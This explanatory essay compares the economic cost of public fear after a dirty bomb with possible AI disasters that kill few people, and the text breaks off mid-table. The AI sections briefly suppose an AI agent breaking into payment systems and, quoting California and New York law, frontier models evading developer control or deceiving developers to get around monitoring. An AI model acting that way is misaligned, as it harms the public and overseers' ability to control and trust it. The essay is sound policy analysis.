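# Dirty bombs, public fear and how people would judge an AI disaster that kills few

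## Dirty bombs, public fear and AI disasters that kill few people

A dirty bomb, which officials call a radiological dispersal device, is a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. It produces no nuclear explosion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian radioactive material, says in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* that a nuclear bomb's blast is millions of times as powerful. Most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or make anyone severely ill, and the explosive would hurt more people than the radioactivity. Analysts still expect one attack to cost billions of dollars, because the authorities would close the contaminated district and many people would stay away after it reopened.

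Psychologists who study risk explain such gaps largely by how much people dread a hazard and how unfamiliar it seems. A similar gap could open if an artificial intelligence (AI) system failed or was misused in a way that cost a great deal but killed hardly anyone. Whether people would react to such an event as they do to radiation is an open question.

Dirty bombs returned to the news in November 2026, when US outlets reported intelligence that Iran was planning to set one off in Washington. News Radio 540, in *Trump Sounds Off On Iran Dirty Bomb Report* (2026), reported that White House officials knew of no credible threat and that Iran denied the allegation. In CBS News' *What's a dirty bomb?* (2026), a Baltimore station examined what such an attack could mean for neighboring Maryland.

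### Why the radiation would harm few people

A dirty bomb would probably kill few people, mostly because radioactive material becomes less concentrated as it spreads, and the harm from radiation tends to rise in proportion to the dose a body absorbs. The National Academies judged it very difficult to give many people doses high enough to cause immediate illness or death, in *Radiological Attack* (2004), a fact sheet written with the US Department of Homeland Security. The average American receives about a third of a rem (a unit of radiation dose) each year, mostly from natural sources, and people show no symptoms at 15 rems.

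Radiation can also cause cancer, which develops more slowly. The best evidence comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Among those who received up to 10 rems, radiation accounted for less than 1% of cancers. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Levi and Kelly (2002) give a rule of thumb that if 2,500 people each receive one rem, one of them will die of a cancer caused by the radiation. Doctors could not identify that person, because cancer kills about one in five Americans anyway. Levi and Kelly acknowledge that the rule is uncertain at low doses, for which there are no good statistics. Experts instead extrapolate from higher doses and assume that no dose is entirely harmless.

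The low death toll depends partly on evacuation and clean-up. In one of the attacks that Levi and Kelly simulated, residents who stayed in the worst 20 or so city blocks for 30 years, with no clean-up, would face an added one-in-ten risk of dying of cancer. The low death toll therefore doesn't prove that evacuation and clean-up are unnecessary.

### A weapon of mass disruption

Analysts called dirty bombs "weapons of mass disruption", in contrast to "weapons of mass destruction", because they exploit public fear of something invisible and can put part of a city off limits for a long time. Levi and Kelly's "Weapons of Mass Disruption" opens with an invented attack in which the few injuries come mostly from traffic accidents as crowds flee, residents refuse to come back, and the final cost reaches tens of billions of dollars. The NRC later adopted the phrase, and describes contamination and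 anxiety as an attacker's major objectives.

Fear directly causes some of the disruption. The National Academies expected that people unsure whether they had been exposed would go to medical centres and get in the way of treating the injured. They also expected some residents to hesitate to return to a district after workers had cleaned it.

The size of the area closed also depends on official standards, which are a matter of choice. When Levi and Kelly wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended abandoning an area if clean-up could not reduce the added risk of cancer death to about one in 10,000, which they compare to the risk from 25 chest X-rays over a lifetime. The NRC typically accepted a risk of one in 500. The same explosion would therefore close a much larger area under the EPA's rule than under the NRC's. Levi and Kelly thought the stricter rule suited peacetime,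 when it was meant to restrain corporate polluters, but that a government facing the loss of part of a city might have to accept more risk.

Nobody had used such a weapon when they wrote, mainly because armies found its effects too slow and unpredictable to decide a battle. This limits the evidence, because estimates of what an attack would cost have to come from models, and evidence of how people behave around radiation has to come from accidents and other incidents.

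### AI disasters with few deaths

A low-casualty AI disaster is an event, caused by an AI system or by someone's misuse of one, that does very large economic or psychological damage but kills or injures few people. Some invented examples:

- An AI agent breaks into the software that clears card payments and stops it for a week across a whole country. Shops lose their trade and families cannot pay for food, but the failure itself injures nobody.
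- Criminals use an AI system to disable a hospital group's computer network. Staff turn ambulances away and postpone operations.
- Automated trading systems act on a false report, all sell at once, and wipe out a large part of many people's savings in an afternoon.

The hospital case is borderline under this definition. If the network stays down long enough, patients will die from lack of treatment, and the event will no longer be one with few casualties.

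California law already counts some AI disasters that kill few people as catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.) An incident that hurts nobody can therefore still count as a catastrophe if the property losses are large enough.

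New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now defines the threshold in the same words, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has followed with a definition that takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes that definition as virtually identical.

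Earlier drafts set a higher casualty threshold. California Assembly committee staff gave it as 100 people in their summary of a previous text of SB 53, and a December 2025 comparison on the legal site Mondaq still listed 100 deaths for New York. Both states settled on 50 and kept the $1 billion threshold for property damage. Together, the final thresholds work out to $20 million of property damage for each person killed or seriously hurt, although neither legislature proposed this as an exchange rate.

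The law covers less than the plain definition does. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

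The payment example fits easily if the agent acted alone and ran on a large enough model. The hospital example may not, since criminals who directed the attack closely would be supplying the human oversight. The trading example probably falls outside, however large the losses, because selling on bad information is neither a cyberattack nor a crime. (An AI system that helped someone build a dirty bomb would satisfy the first item, so the two subjects of this comparison can meet in one event.)

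It is also unclear how much of the lost money would count toward the threshold. California and New York both define property as "tangible or intangible property", which covers more than buildings and machines, but it is less clear whether it covers a week of lost sales. Economists call this kind of loss business interruption, which is output lost because a place or system is out of use. It could be most of the damage in the payment example. Distress, fear and lost trust do not count toward the threshold.

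### Disproportionate to what?

People often call the reaction to a dirty bomb disproportionate. Whether it is depends on the measure, and people use at least three: the number of deaths, the direct damage, and the future harm that the event gives people reason to expect.

US agencies disagree about the first two. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) that the agencies largely agreed about the threat and the weak points but disagreed about which consequences to count. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security give primary weight to economic and social damage, while the NRC bases its rules on certain deaths and health effects. GAO's Allison Bawden told The Washington Times (2024) that "the NRC is assessing risk on how many people will die," and the NRC confirmed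 that immediate deaths and radiation illness remained its main concern. As a result, the other two agencies run programmes to secure material beyond what the NRC requires. The NRC's position is a little odd, since its own account of the dirty bomb describes disruption as the weapon's whole purpose.

A disaster's death toll depends on which deaths people attribute to it. In modelling by Sandia National Laboratories that GAO has cited, a large dirty bomb causes no prompt deaths from radiation, but the evacuation causes 1,500. An official who counts only radiation deaths will call the bomb almost harmless and overlook the evacuation deaths, which are a reason to plan evacuations better and perhaps to order fewer of them.

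The boundary of direct damage is similarly unclear. GAO's definition of socioeconomic consequences includes people who cannot go home because of "actual or feared contamination". Actual contamination is damage, but feared contamination is already part of the reaction, and counting it as damage makes the reaction look more proportionate than it was.

The third yardstick, expected future harm, can reverse the verdict. Suppose that before a payment failure, people put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 100,000 in the next ten years at 1 in 1,000, which comes to 100 expected deaths. The failure kills nobody, but afterwards they put the chance at 1 in 100, or 1,000 expected deaths. Any costly response is excessive by the first yardstick because nobody died, but an expensive one could be worth the money by the third because the failure revealed 900 more expected deaths than people had assumed.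 Risk researchers use the term "signal value" for how much an accident seems to reveal about the chance of similar or worse ones to come.

The obvious worry is that this yardstick can excuse anything, since a frightened person can always name a larger catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, supplies a check:

odds after the event = odds before × (chance of the event if the danger is real ÷ chance of the event if it is not)

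Raising the estimated chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 multiplies the odds by about ten. That is justified only if such a failure was about ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A failure in which an AI system escaped its operators' control might come close to that ratio, but a botched software update would not, even if it stopped as many payments and frightened as many people.

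California and New York have put a version of this third yardstick into law. Developers in California must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Most kinds of incident must involve some actual harm to qualify. But an incident also qualifies if a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report such deception because of the risk it reveals, even if it injures nobody and damages nothing.

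### From radiation to AI

The argument for applying the radiation findings to AI is that the two risks are similar. People cannot see radiation or what happens inside an AI model, and both can do harm through systems that bystanders did not choose and do not control. If those qualities make people fear radiation, they should make people fear AI to some extent too.

But a dirty bomb contaminates a limited area, which the police can close and the public can avoid. A suspect AI model may be in use in a bank, a hospital and a phone at the same time, which could make avoidance much more costly, or so inconvenient that people give it up within days.

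Emergency crews carry instruments that readily detect radiation, and the National Academies note that once someone can estimate a person's dose, a lot is known about its effects. Much of the unfamiliarity with radiation is therefore among the public, and a credible official with a meter can reduce it. No comparable instrument can show a bank's customers that an AI system is safe to use again. Experts share much of the public's uncertainty about AI, so a reaction that looks excessive for radiation might be easier to defend for AI.

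It is therefore unclear whether the public and governments would respond to a low-casualty AI disaster as research on dreaded and unfamiliar hazards predicts. It is also unclear whether that response would be wrong, judged by the harm still to come.

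## How a dirty bomb's economic cost outgrows its damage

Apart from the bill for cleaning up, the billions of dollars that analysts expect a dirty bomb to cost would come mostly from three kinds of loss:

- The authorities close the contaminated district, and the businesses inside it stop producing. This is business interruption, and it would happen even if nobody were afraid.
- Once the district reopens, some workers refuse to go back or ask for more pay, and some customers take their money elsewhere.
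- Investors want a higher return before they put money into the district, because they worry about leftover contamination, a second attack or the district's reputation. Offices go unbuilt, and firms gradually shrink or leave.

Fear causes only the losses that arise when workers and customers avoid the area and investors become cautious. Economists who model disasters call these losses behavioural effects. If people keep avoiding the area because they associate it with the hazard, researchers call this stigma.

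The distinction between the cost of closure and the cost of fear is a little artificial. Officials decide when to reopen a district partly by what the public will accept, and a reopened port stays idle if dock workers won't enter it. But the distinction matters for policy, because quicker cleaning shortens the closure but may not reassure investors.

### A simulated attack on Los Angeles

Giesecke, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events*, tried to estimate the economic cost of the fear. They simulated an attack on the financial district of Los Angeles using a computable general equilibrium model, which represents how wages, prices and output across a whole economy adjust to a shock. The model covered 436 industries in Los Angeles County.

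They took the attack from a planning scenario of the Department of Homeland Security. The explosions kill 180 people and seriously injure 270, another 20,000 people may need decontamination and treatment, and radioactive material settles on about 36 city blocks. (This is a low death toll only in relation to the money involved. It is well above the 50 deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53.)

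The researchers then asked Los Angeles officials how long the district would stay shut. The quickest option was to wash the streets down with fire hoses and deal with the sewers later. The slowest was to strip or replace contaminated surfaces, or even whole buildings. They settled on a cleanup between these two, which would close one zip code for 30 days.

That zip code produces about $16.8 billion of output a year, so a month's closure costs about $1.4 billion. Knock-on losses in the rest of the county raise the figure to $1.87 billion. The model's results for the year of the attack, and for a typical year between five and ten years later, were as follows:

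| Source of loss | Year of the attack | Typical later year |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of the district | $1,870 million | none |
| Deaths and injuries | $27 million | none |
| Higher returns demanded by investors | $22 million | $2,941 million |
| Lower prices offered by outside customers | $6 million | $66 million |
| Higher wages demanded by workers | $7 million | $41 million |
| Total | $1,932 million | $3,049 million |

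Closure accounts for 97% of the loss in the first year, and fear for less than 2%. Fear costs so little at first because the model holds the county's population and capital (its buildings and equipment) fixed for that year. Investors cut back, but investment is only about a tenth of the county's economy, and much of what the affected firms buy comes from elsewhere. By the later year, people and capital have had time to leave, and the county has about 0.8% less capital and 0.5% less employment than it otherwise would.

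The figure for deaths and injuries is so low because it covers only lost work. The 180 deaths come to about $7.5 million, a year's wages for the four-fifths of the victims who had jobs. US agencies that evaluate safety rules use a value closer to $10 million for each life. At that value, the deaths alone would come to $1.8 billion, about as much as the closure. So the damage looks small next to the economic cost partly because the figure leaves out most of the harm people would care about.

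### Where the $15 billion comes from

Giesecke and colleagues modelled only the two moments in the table. To get a total they joined them with straight lines, "for argument", as they put it. The yearly cost of fear climbs from $35 million in the year of the attack to $3,049 million five years later, and then falls to nothing by the tenth year:

year of the attack to year 5: 6 × (35 + 3,049) ÷ 2 = $9,252 million

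years 6 to 9: 4 × 3,049 ÷ 2 = $6,098 million

That brings the total to $15.35 billion, about eight times the ordinary loss of $1.897 billion from closure, deaths and injuries. Discounting later losses at 5% a year lowers the total to $12.1 billion, still more than six times the ordinary loss.

One assumption about investors accounts for $2.9 billion of the $3.0 billion in the later year. It was based on earlier studies of property prices, which had found that hazards such as waste sites and disease outbreaks lower the price of nearby property by 0% to 36%. Giesecke and colleagues chose 15%, which is roughly the middle of that range and close to the fall in house prices that another economist had found during an unexplained cluster of childhood leukaemia. They liked the leukaemia case because the danger appeared suddenly and nobody knew how large it was.

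They then turned the fall in prices into a demand for higher returns, using Tobin's Q, the ratio of an asset's market value to the cost of replacing it. With Q at 1.25 to begin with, a 15% fall lowers it by 0.19. They multiplied this by 0.13, a factor that combines a 5% interest rate with 7% yearly depreciation:

extra return demanded ≈ 0.13 × 0.19 ≈ 0.024

Investors who would have accepted 12% a year therefore now want about 14.4%, an increase of a fifth.

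The totals depend heavily on the choice of 15%. The table below shows roughly what they would be with other values from the same range, if the investors' part of the loss changed in proportion and everything else stayed the same.

| Assumed fall in property prices | Cost of fear in the peak year | Cost over ten years | Multiple of the ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion | 0.3 |
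| 5% | $1.1 billion | $5.5 billion | 3 |
| 15% (used in the study) | $3.0 billion | $15.4 billion | 8 |
| 36% | $7.2 billion | $36 billion | 19 |

The low values are plausible. One of the studies behind the range found that homes near America's worst toxic waste sites rose in price by 0.7% to 4.7% after a clean-up, but its data were also consistent with no effect.

The assumptions about workers and customers had much less effect. For workers, Giesecke and colleagues assumed a raise of 0.25%, half of the smallest premium that American employees receive for dangerous jobs, and described this figure as illustrative. For customers, they assumed that buyers outside the county would pay 25% less for things like food, hotel rooms and entertainment from the district. Precedents for this discount ranged from about 4%, inferred from the fall in foreign tourism to Sweden after the Chernobyl accident,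 to 54%, the drop in the price of Swedish reindeer meat that year.

Across the county, the assumed rise in the cost of capital was almost 90 times as large as the assumed rise in wages, and the researchers acknowledge that this explains the gap between the two results in the table. The table therefore doesn't show that investors are more fearful than workers.

The later-year loss also looks high for one reopened zip code. It equals almost a third of the district's annual contribution to the economy, although the model spreads the loss over the county. The figure covers only Los Angeles County. An investor who avoids the district may build in San Diego or Phoenix instead, so the national loss would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

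Rose, in *Behavioral economic consequences of disasters*, argues that governments should count the fear-related losses they prevent as a benefit when they decide what to spend on disaster preparation and recovery. This is sensible in principle, but on the figures above, a programme to prevent or calm the fear could look worth either half a billion dollars or thirty-six billion, depending on which study of property prices an official chose.

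### What 625 people said they would do

Giesecke, Burns and colleagues (2012) published a revised version under the same title in *Risk Analysis*, replacing some of the borrowed numbers with survey results. According to a University of Southern California release, *Researchers study costs of 'dirty bomb' attack in L.A* (2012), they showed 625 people across the country a mock newspaper article and newscasts about the attack. 41% said they would still not consider shopping or dining in the district six months after the attack. On average, employees wanted 25% more pay to return to their jobs.

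Burns adds in *RDD Attack on Los Angeles* that people were most reluctant to buy products that might be contaminated and to use inessential services that would take them near the site. This suggests that they were thinking about exposure and not just recoiling from the whole city. They were much less put off by an earthquake with a similar death toll.

The published study reports that fear would cost about 15 times as much as the immediate damage, up from eight times in the working paper. The ratio rose mainly because the estimate of the immediate damage fell from $1.9 billion to just over $1 billion. The estimated cost of fear is roughly $15 billion in both versions, out of a total of nearly $16 billion in the published one.

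The total moved surprisingly little, given that the wage figures differ by a factor of 100. In the working paper, a 0.25% raise costs the county $41 million in a typical later year. If the effect grew in proportion, a 25% raise would cost about $4.1 billion a year, more than all the fear-related losses in the working paper combined. The published version presumably used the survey answers more cautiously than that, assumed they applied for a shorter time, or offset them with a lower figure for investors. According to the abstract, the researchers supplemented the survey with earlier findings on the value of stigmatised assets, so the investors' part still didn't come from the survey alone.

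Earlier results show how unsettled the ratio was. *Public Response* (Burns 2009), a set of slides from August 2009, reported a preliminary run of a Los Angeles model in which required returns, wages and spending each shifted by 3%. Stigma and the extra returns and wages added 155% to the direct loss, a ratio of about one and a half.

There are good reasons to doubt that people would do what they said in the survey. Respondents could say they would want a 25% raise without risking their jobs. An office worker with a mortgage may well return for the old salary once the office has reopened and colleagues are back. Employers can also fill jobs with the people who worry least, so they don't need to satisfy the average worker. Restaurants can likewise survive on the 59% who did not rule out a visit, at least if those people come more often.

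The study could also underestimate how many people would stay away. Participants saw only a few minutes of invented news. After weeks of real coverage, some of those who said they would go back might be too afraid to.

People's behavior after real attacks is probably better evidence. The slides by Burns give half-lives for several reactions, meaning the time each took to shrink by half. The drop in London Underground passengers after the July 2005 bombings had a half-life of about 45 days, and the drop in US domestic air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had one of about 90 days. The only figure for investors comes from the 2008 financial crisis, when a common measure of stock market fear had a half-life of 65 days.

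A reaction with a half-life of 90 days falls to about 6% of its initial size after a year and to less than a millionth after five. In the Los Angeles estimate, investors still demand the full premium five years after the bomb, which is hard to reconcile with such a fast decline.

They may not measure the same thing, though. Nothing harmful remained in the tunnels once the Underground was running again, whereas a buyer of property in a contaminated district might reasonably ask whether the cleaners had missed some radioactive material. Better evidence would come from real contamination, such as the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil. Without that evidence, ten years of stigma is better treated as a pessimistic scenario than as a forecast.

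### The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach

A study of a different target reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fear. In *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks on the Ports*, Rosoff and von Winterfeldt (2007) estimated the effects of an attack that contaminated the neighbouring harbours of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which then handled 44% of US imports. They expected tens or at most hundreds of cancers, appearing years later, and economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

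Most of that money would be lost because the ports were shut. The researchers did not know how long this would last, so they tried several lengths. Fifteen days would cost only about $300 million, since most ships would wait offshore and businesses could get supplies through other ports. A shutdown of 120 days would cost $63 billion. It is eight times as long but about 200 times as expensive, because by then factories and shops across the country have run out of things they need. (For a full year the paper gives $252 billion in one place and $100 billion in another, so the top of the range is best taken loosely.)

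The fear-related losses were much smaller. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt assumed that property values in the affected area would drop by 25% and business activity by 10% for a year, and that both would then recover. The lost property value came to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the lost business to billions at most. They thought people and the economy would be resilient, with evacuated workers working from hotels or relatives' homes and firms eventually moving back.

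Property prices fell further in their study than in the Los Angeles study, but fear cost far less because the fall lasted only one year. How long the stigma lasts seems to matter more than its initial strength. Neither team had measured the stigma from a dirty bomb.

But the cost of the shutdown includes some effects of fear. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt list dock workers' worries about going back and shippers' worries about sending goods there among the reasons the ports might stay closed. If frightened dock workers turned a 15-day closure into a 120-day one, almost all of the $63 billion would be due to avoidance, even though it is counted as a shutdown cost.

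Another study of downtown Los Angeles, *The Economic Impacts of a Terrorist Attack on the Downtown Los Angeles Financial District*, left out fear. Richardson, Gordon and colleagues assumed that the authorities would evacuate the area within about 100 metres of the explosion for a year, and a longer strip downwind for a month. If every affected firm shut or left the region for that time, the loss would be about $6.1 billion. If they all found offices elsewhere in the region, the loss would be close to zero. The City of Los Angeles would still lose $1.6 billion, but places such as Torrance and Glendale would gain most of that.

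After the attack on the World Trade Center, more than 95% of the 1,100 businesses in the area survived by relocating, mostly to somewhere nearby, as Giesecke and colleagues note. Most took two to four months to move, which is too slow to help much in a 30-day closure. But office staff can work from home in the meantime, and far more of them are set up to do so now than when these economists were writing, so the economists' estimates for a financial district are probably too high. Port work can't move home in the same way because it depends on cranes at the site.

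### Invisible radiation and strict clean-up rules

A dirty bomb closes a district for weeks or years because the radioactive material stays where it lands and the law limits how much may remain. The invisibility of radiation, which people often use to explain the cost, can't be the whole explanation. An invisible gas that dispersed within an hour might terrify a city, but the authorities could reopen the streets the next day.

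The clean-up limit can affect the cost more than anything else in the calculation. For the largest attack on the ports, Rosoff and von Winterfeldt cite an estimate of clean-up costs in the trillions of dollars. It assumed that workers would clean until nobody received more than 0.015 rem a year from the contamination, which is the EPA's standard and about a twentieth of an average American's yearly dose. It also assumed that the waste would go to specially licensed sites. With the same radiation and the same public fear, a limit of 0.1 rem and disposal costs closer to those of an ordinary landfill reduce the bill by a factor of 1,000.

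Reichmuth, Short and colleagues also found in *Economic Consequences of a Rad/Nuc Attack* (2005) that the cost depended heavily on the clean-up standard. They noted that the United States had none for dirty bombs, so the agency's existing rules would apply by default.

The government has tried to loosen clean-up standards. In January 2006 the Department of Homeland Security issued guidelines that in some cases allowed far less strict standards than those for toxic waste sites and nuclear plants. Critics said this would expose returning residents to a high risk of cancer, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Issues Cleanup Guidelines for Dirty Bomb Attack* (2006). The argument was still going on in 2013, when Nextgov's *White House Supports Rollback of Cleanup Standards for Nuclear Incidents* (2013) described a draft report that urged communities to accept a "new normal" and to weigh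 public finances and the return of commerce alongside health. Richardson and colleagues had already concluded that the decision on when people could return would be political, because the health effects take so long to appear.

A looser rule makes the closure cheaper, but it might make the fear worse. Residents may stay away if they hear that their street passed a weaker test than a waste dump would have to pass. Because radiation is invisible, they cannot check for themselves and have to trust the officials who relaxed the rule. *Cleanup After a Radiological Attack* (2004), an article in *The Nonproliferation Review*, ties the long-term cost to how readily an area can return to public use. That return also depends on people being willing to use the area.

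Giesecke and colleagues tried to work out how much extra cleaning would pay for itself. Their estimate of investors' fear combined worry about leftover contamination with worry about another attack, and they could not separate the two. For illustration, they split it evenly, which attributed about $6 billion of present-value losses to contamination. Another month of closure would cost $1.9 billion, plus the cost of the cleaning itself, so the extra cleaning would have to remove at least 31% of that $6 billion to be worthwhile. It is unclear whether a second month of people working in protective suits would calm investors or alarm them further.

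None of these studies shows how much of the total cost is due to radiation being invisible. The cost of closure is better supported because economists know roughly what a district or a port produces in a day. That cost depends more on lasting contamination and the rules than on people's inability to see radiation. Invisibility probably matters most for the losses after reopening, which are the least certain.

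### Air travel after September 11

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people across the United States flew and travelled less. Giesecke and colleagues compare two estimates of what this avoidance cost the country. Peter Gordon and colleagues (2007) put the loss at about $240 billion of GDP over nearly two years. Adam Rose and colleagues (2009) put it at about $100 billion. They allowed for the recession that had already begun to reduce air travel before the attacks, and used a model in which households and firms could spend money on other things instead of flights.

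Even the lower figure made up more than 80% of the economic losses that Rose's team attributed to the attacks on the World Trade Center. In *The economic impacts of the September 11 terrorist attacks*, they describe the decline in air travel as the major source of losses away from the site, and attribute it to the social amplification of fear. (Social amplification is the process by which news coverage, institutions and conversation increase the public's response to an event.)

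This is much stronger evidence than a survey, because people actually flew less. But the economists had to estimate how many people would have flown without the attacks, and the $140 billion gap between the two results shows how much depends on that estimate. Some people may also have flown less because new security checks made flying slower and more tiresome, rather than out of fear. And the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so they cannot show that an event with few deaths would have the same effect.

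Researchers have since studied smaller attacks on aviation, again using surveys. Rose, Avetisyan and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Behavioral Responses in the Total Economic Consequences*, estimated the national losses from people's reactions to simulated attacks on an airport and an airliner. Burns (2018), in *Economic Impact of Terrorist Attack and Pre-Crisis Risk Communication*, presented estimates for an airline attack that kills two people. That is close to the kind of event this comparison needs, but the estimates again don't measure what real travellers did.

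The fall in air travel is in one way a better guide to an AI disaster than a dirty bomb would be. People avoided flying because a few planes had been turned into weapons, even in cities like Denver and Atlanta, where no planes were contaminated and no district had to be closed or cleaned. If customers reacted like that to a failure of one company's AI model, firms that had nothing to do with it would lose money too.

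## How researchers measure dread and unfamiliarity

The idea that people fear some hazards because they are dreadful and unfamiliar comes from questionnaires. In the 1970s a group of American psychologists began asking people to rate hazards on qualities such as newness and control, then looked for a few dimensions that would summarise the answers. Researchers call this method the psychometric paradigm. Slovic (1987), one of its founders, presented the research in *Perception of risk* as a basis for "understanding and anticipating public responses to hazards".

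### From ratings to two dimensions

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the first study in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, described how they repeated it in 2013 with nearly the same wording. Their version shows how the method works:

1. They chose the hazards. They kept the original 30, which range from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power.
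2. They asked people how risky each hazard was. The least risky got a score of 10, and one that seemed twice as risky got 20. The instructions told people to think about the risk of dying.
3. They asked people to rate every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether skill or care can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it causes gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.
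4. They averaged the answers, so that each hazard had one score for each quality.
5. They used factor analysis to find out which qualities rise and fall together.

Factor analysis replaces many overlapping scores with a few underlying ones. Here are some invented average ratings for four hazards:

| Hazard | Causes dread | Could kill many at once | Harm is delayed | Poorly understood by those exposed |
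|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dam | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Food colouring | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Reactor | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Hazards that cause dread also tend to be ones that could kill many people. The correlation between the two scores is 0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores for delay and poor understanding are just as closely related. But a hazard's dread score poorly predicts its delay score, with a correlation of only 0.19.

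Two numbers can therefore replace four. If we average the first two columns and then the last two, the dam scores 6.5 and 1.5, and the reactor scores 6.5 on both. Factor analysis does much the same, but gives each quality its own weight, called a loading. Researchers then name each factor based on the qualities with high loadings.

In the real ratings from 2013, two factors captured 84% of the variation in the nine qualities. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, describe a larger version with 18 qualities and a longer list of hazards, which produced two groups of qualities:

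- **Dread risk:** people feel dread, cannot control the risk, and did not choose it. It could cause a catastrophe, possibly a global one, and the consequences are fatal. It is unfair, threatens future generations, is growing, is hard to reduce, and affects the person answering.
- **Unknown risk:** people cannot observe the hazard, the harm is delayed, the risk is new, and neither science nor the people exposed understand it well.

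Dread predicted what people wanted done about a hazard better than unfamiliarity did. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted strict regulation. Experts' risk ratings depended much less on either factor and mostly followed expected deaths per year.

### Reactors, X-rays, cars and dams

On the larger map, nuclear reactors score high on both dread and unknown risk. Large dams are dreaded but well understood. Cars score low on both. Diagnostic X-rays score toward the unknown end but cause little dread, which puts them near oral contraceptives and Valium.

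Fox-Glassman and Weber used 30 hazards, including three of the four here but not dams. The table gives the average ratings for those three, with two scales reversed so that a higher number always means more of the quality named.

| Quality | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes dread | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
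| Hard to control | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Harm is delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| New | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Overall riskiness (lowest = 10) | 64 | 20 | 50 |

People ranked the 30 hazards by riskiness in nearly the same order in 2013 as in 1978. The biggest change was that nuclear power seemed more familiar. In 1978 it was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it ranked only tenth out of 30 on unknown risk but still caused a lot of dread, so a technology can apparently become familiar without becoming much less frightening.

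The comparison is rough, though. The first study surveyed members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, while the second had 75 usable responses from paid online workers across the country. Fox-Glassman and Weber say the samples are too small for a quantitative comparison, and that their study can't explain why nuclear power moved.

### Invisibility is one ingredient

In the psychometric research, being impossible to observe is only one of five qualities that make up unknown risk, and the original nine-quality questionnaire did not include it. The finding that people dread nuclear power therefore isn't evidence that they dread it because radiation is invisible, although popular explanations of the fear of radiation often begin there.

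X-rays, which are as invisible as the radiation from a reactor, are the best reason to doubt that invisibility alone makes people afraid. In the 2013 ratings, people thought that patients understood X-rays about as poorly as the public understood nuclear power, and that harm from X-rays took even longer to appear. Yet they rated X-rays less than a third as risky as nuclear power. The large differences were in dread, the number of people who might die at once, and the chance that a mishap would be fatal. Usefulness doesn't explain the gap, since people rated nuclear power as more beneficial than X-rays (58 against 44).

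In the original team's data, League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards and X-rays as 22nd, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. League members therefore worried far more than experts did about nuclear power and less about X-rays, though both are sources of radiation. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by the same three psychologists, found that nuclear power was at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. It described X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded.

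This test is imperfect because an X-ray differs from a reactor accident in many other ways. A doctor recommends the X-ray, the patient agrees, and the exposure ends when the machine stops. Invisibility might still make a hazard seem worse to people who already dread it. A dirty bomb's radiation is invisible, like an X-ray's, but the bomb resembles a reactor accident in most of the ways that seem to matter. There is good reason to expect people to fear it, mostly because of the qualities that make people dread a hazard.

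### Averages and individuals

The main critic of the method has been Lennart Sjöberg, a risk researcher at the Stockholm School of Economics. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he argued that its apparent success comes largely from averaging. When researchers average the answers for each hazard, careless answers and real disagreements both cancel out, leaving averages that correlate closely. Analyses of these averages seemed to explain 60% or more of the variation in perceived risk, but Sjöberg put the figure for individuals at about 20%. An earlier abstract, *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, calls the method's claim to explanatory power a "statistical illusion".

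Slovic and colleagues, who founded this approach, used the answers of 95 people to calculate how closely each quality was related to perceived risk. They first compared the averages for 30 hazards, then compared people's answers about a single hazard. The relationship could be much weaker in the second comparison.

| Quality | Across 30 hazards, using averages | Between people, typical hazard | Between people, nuclear power |
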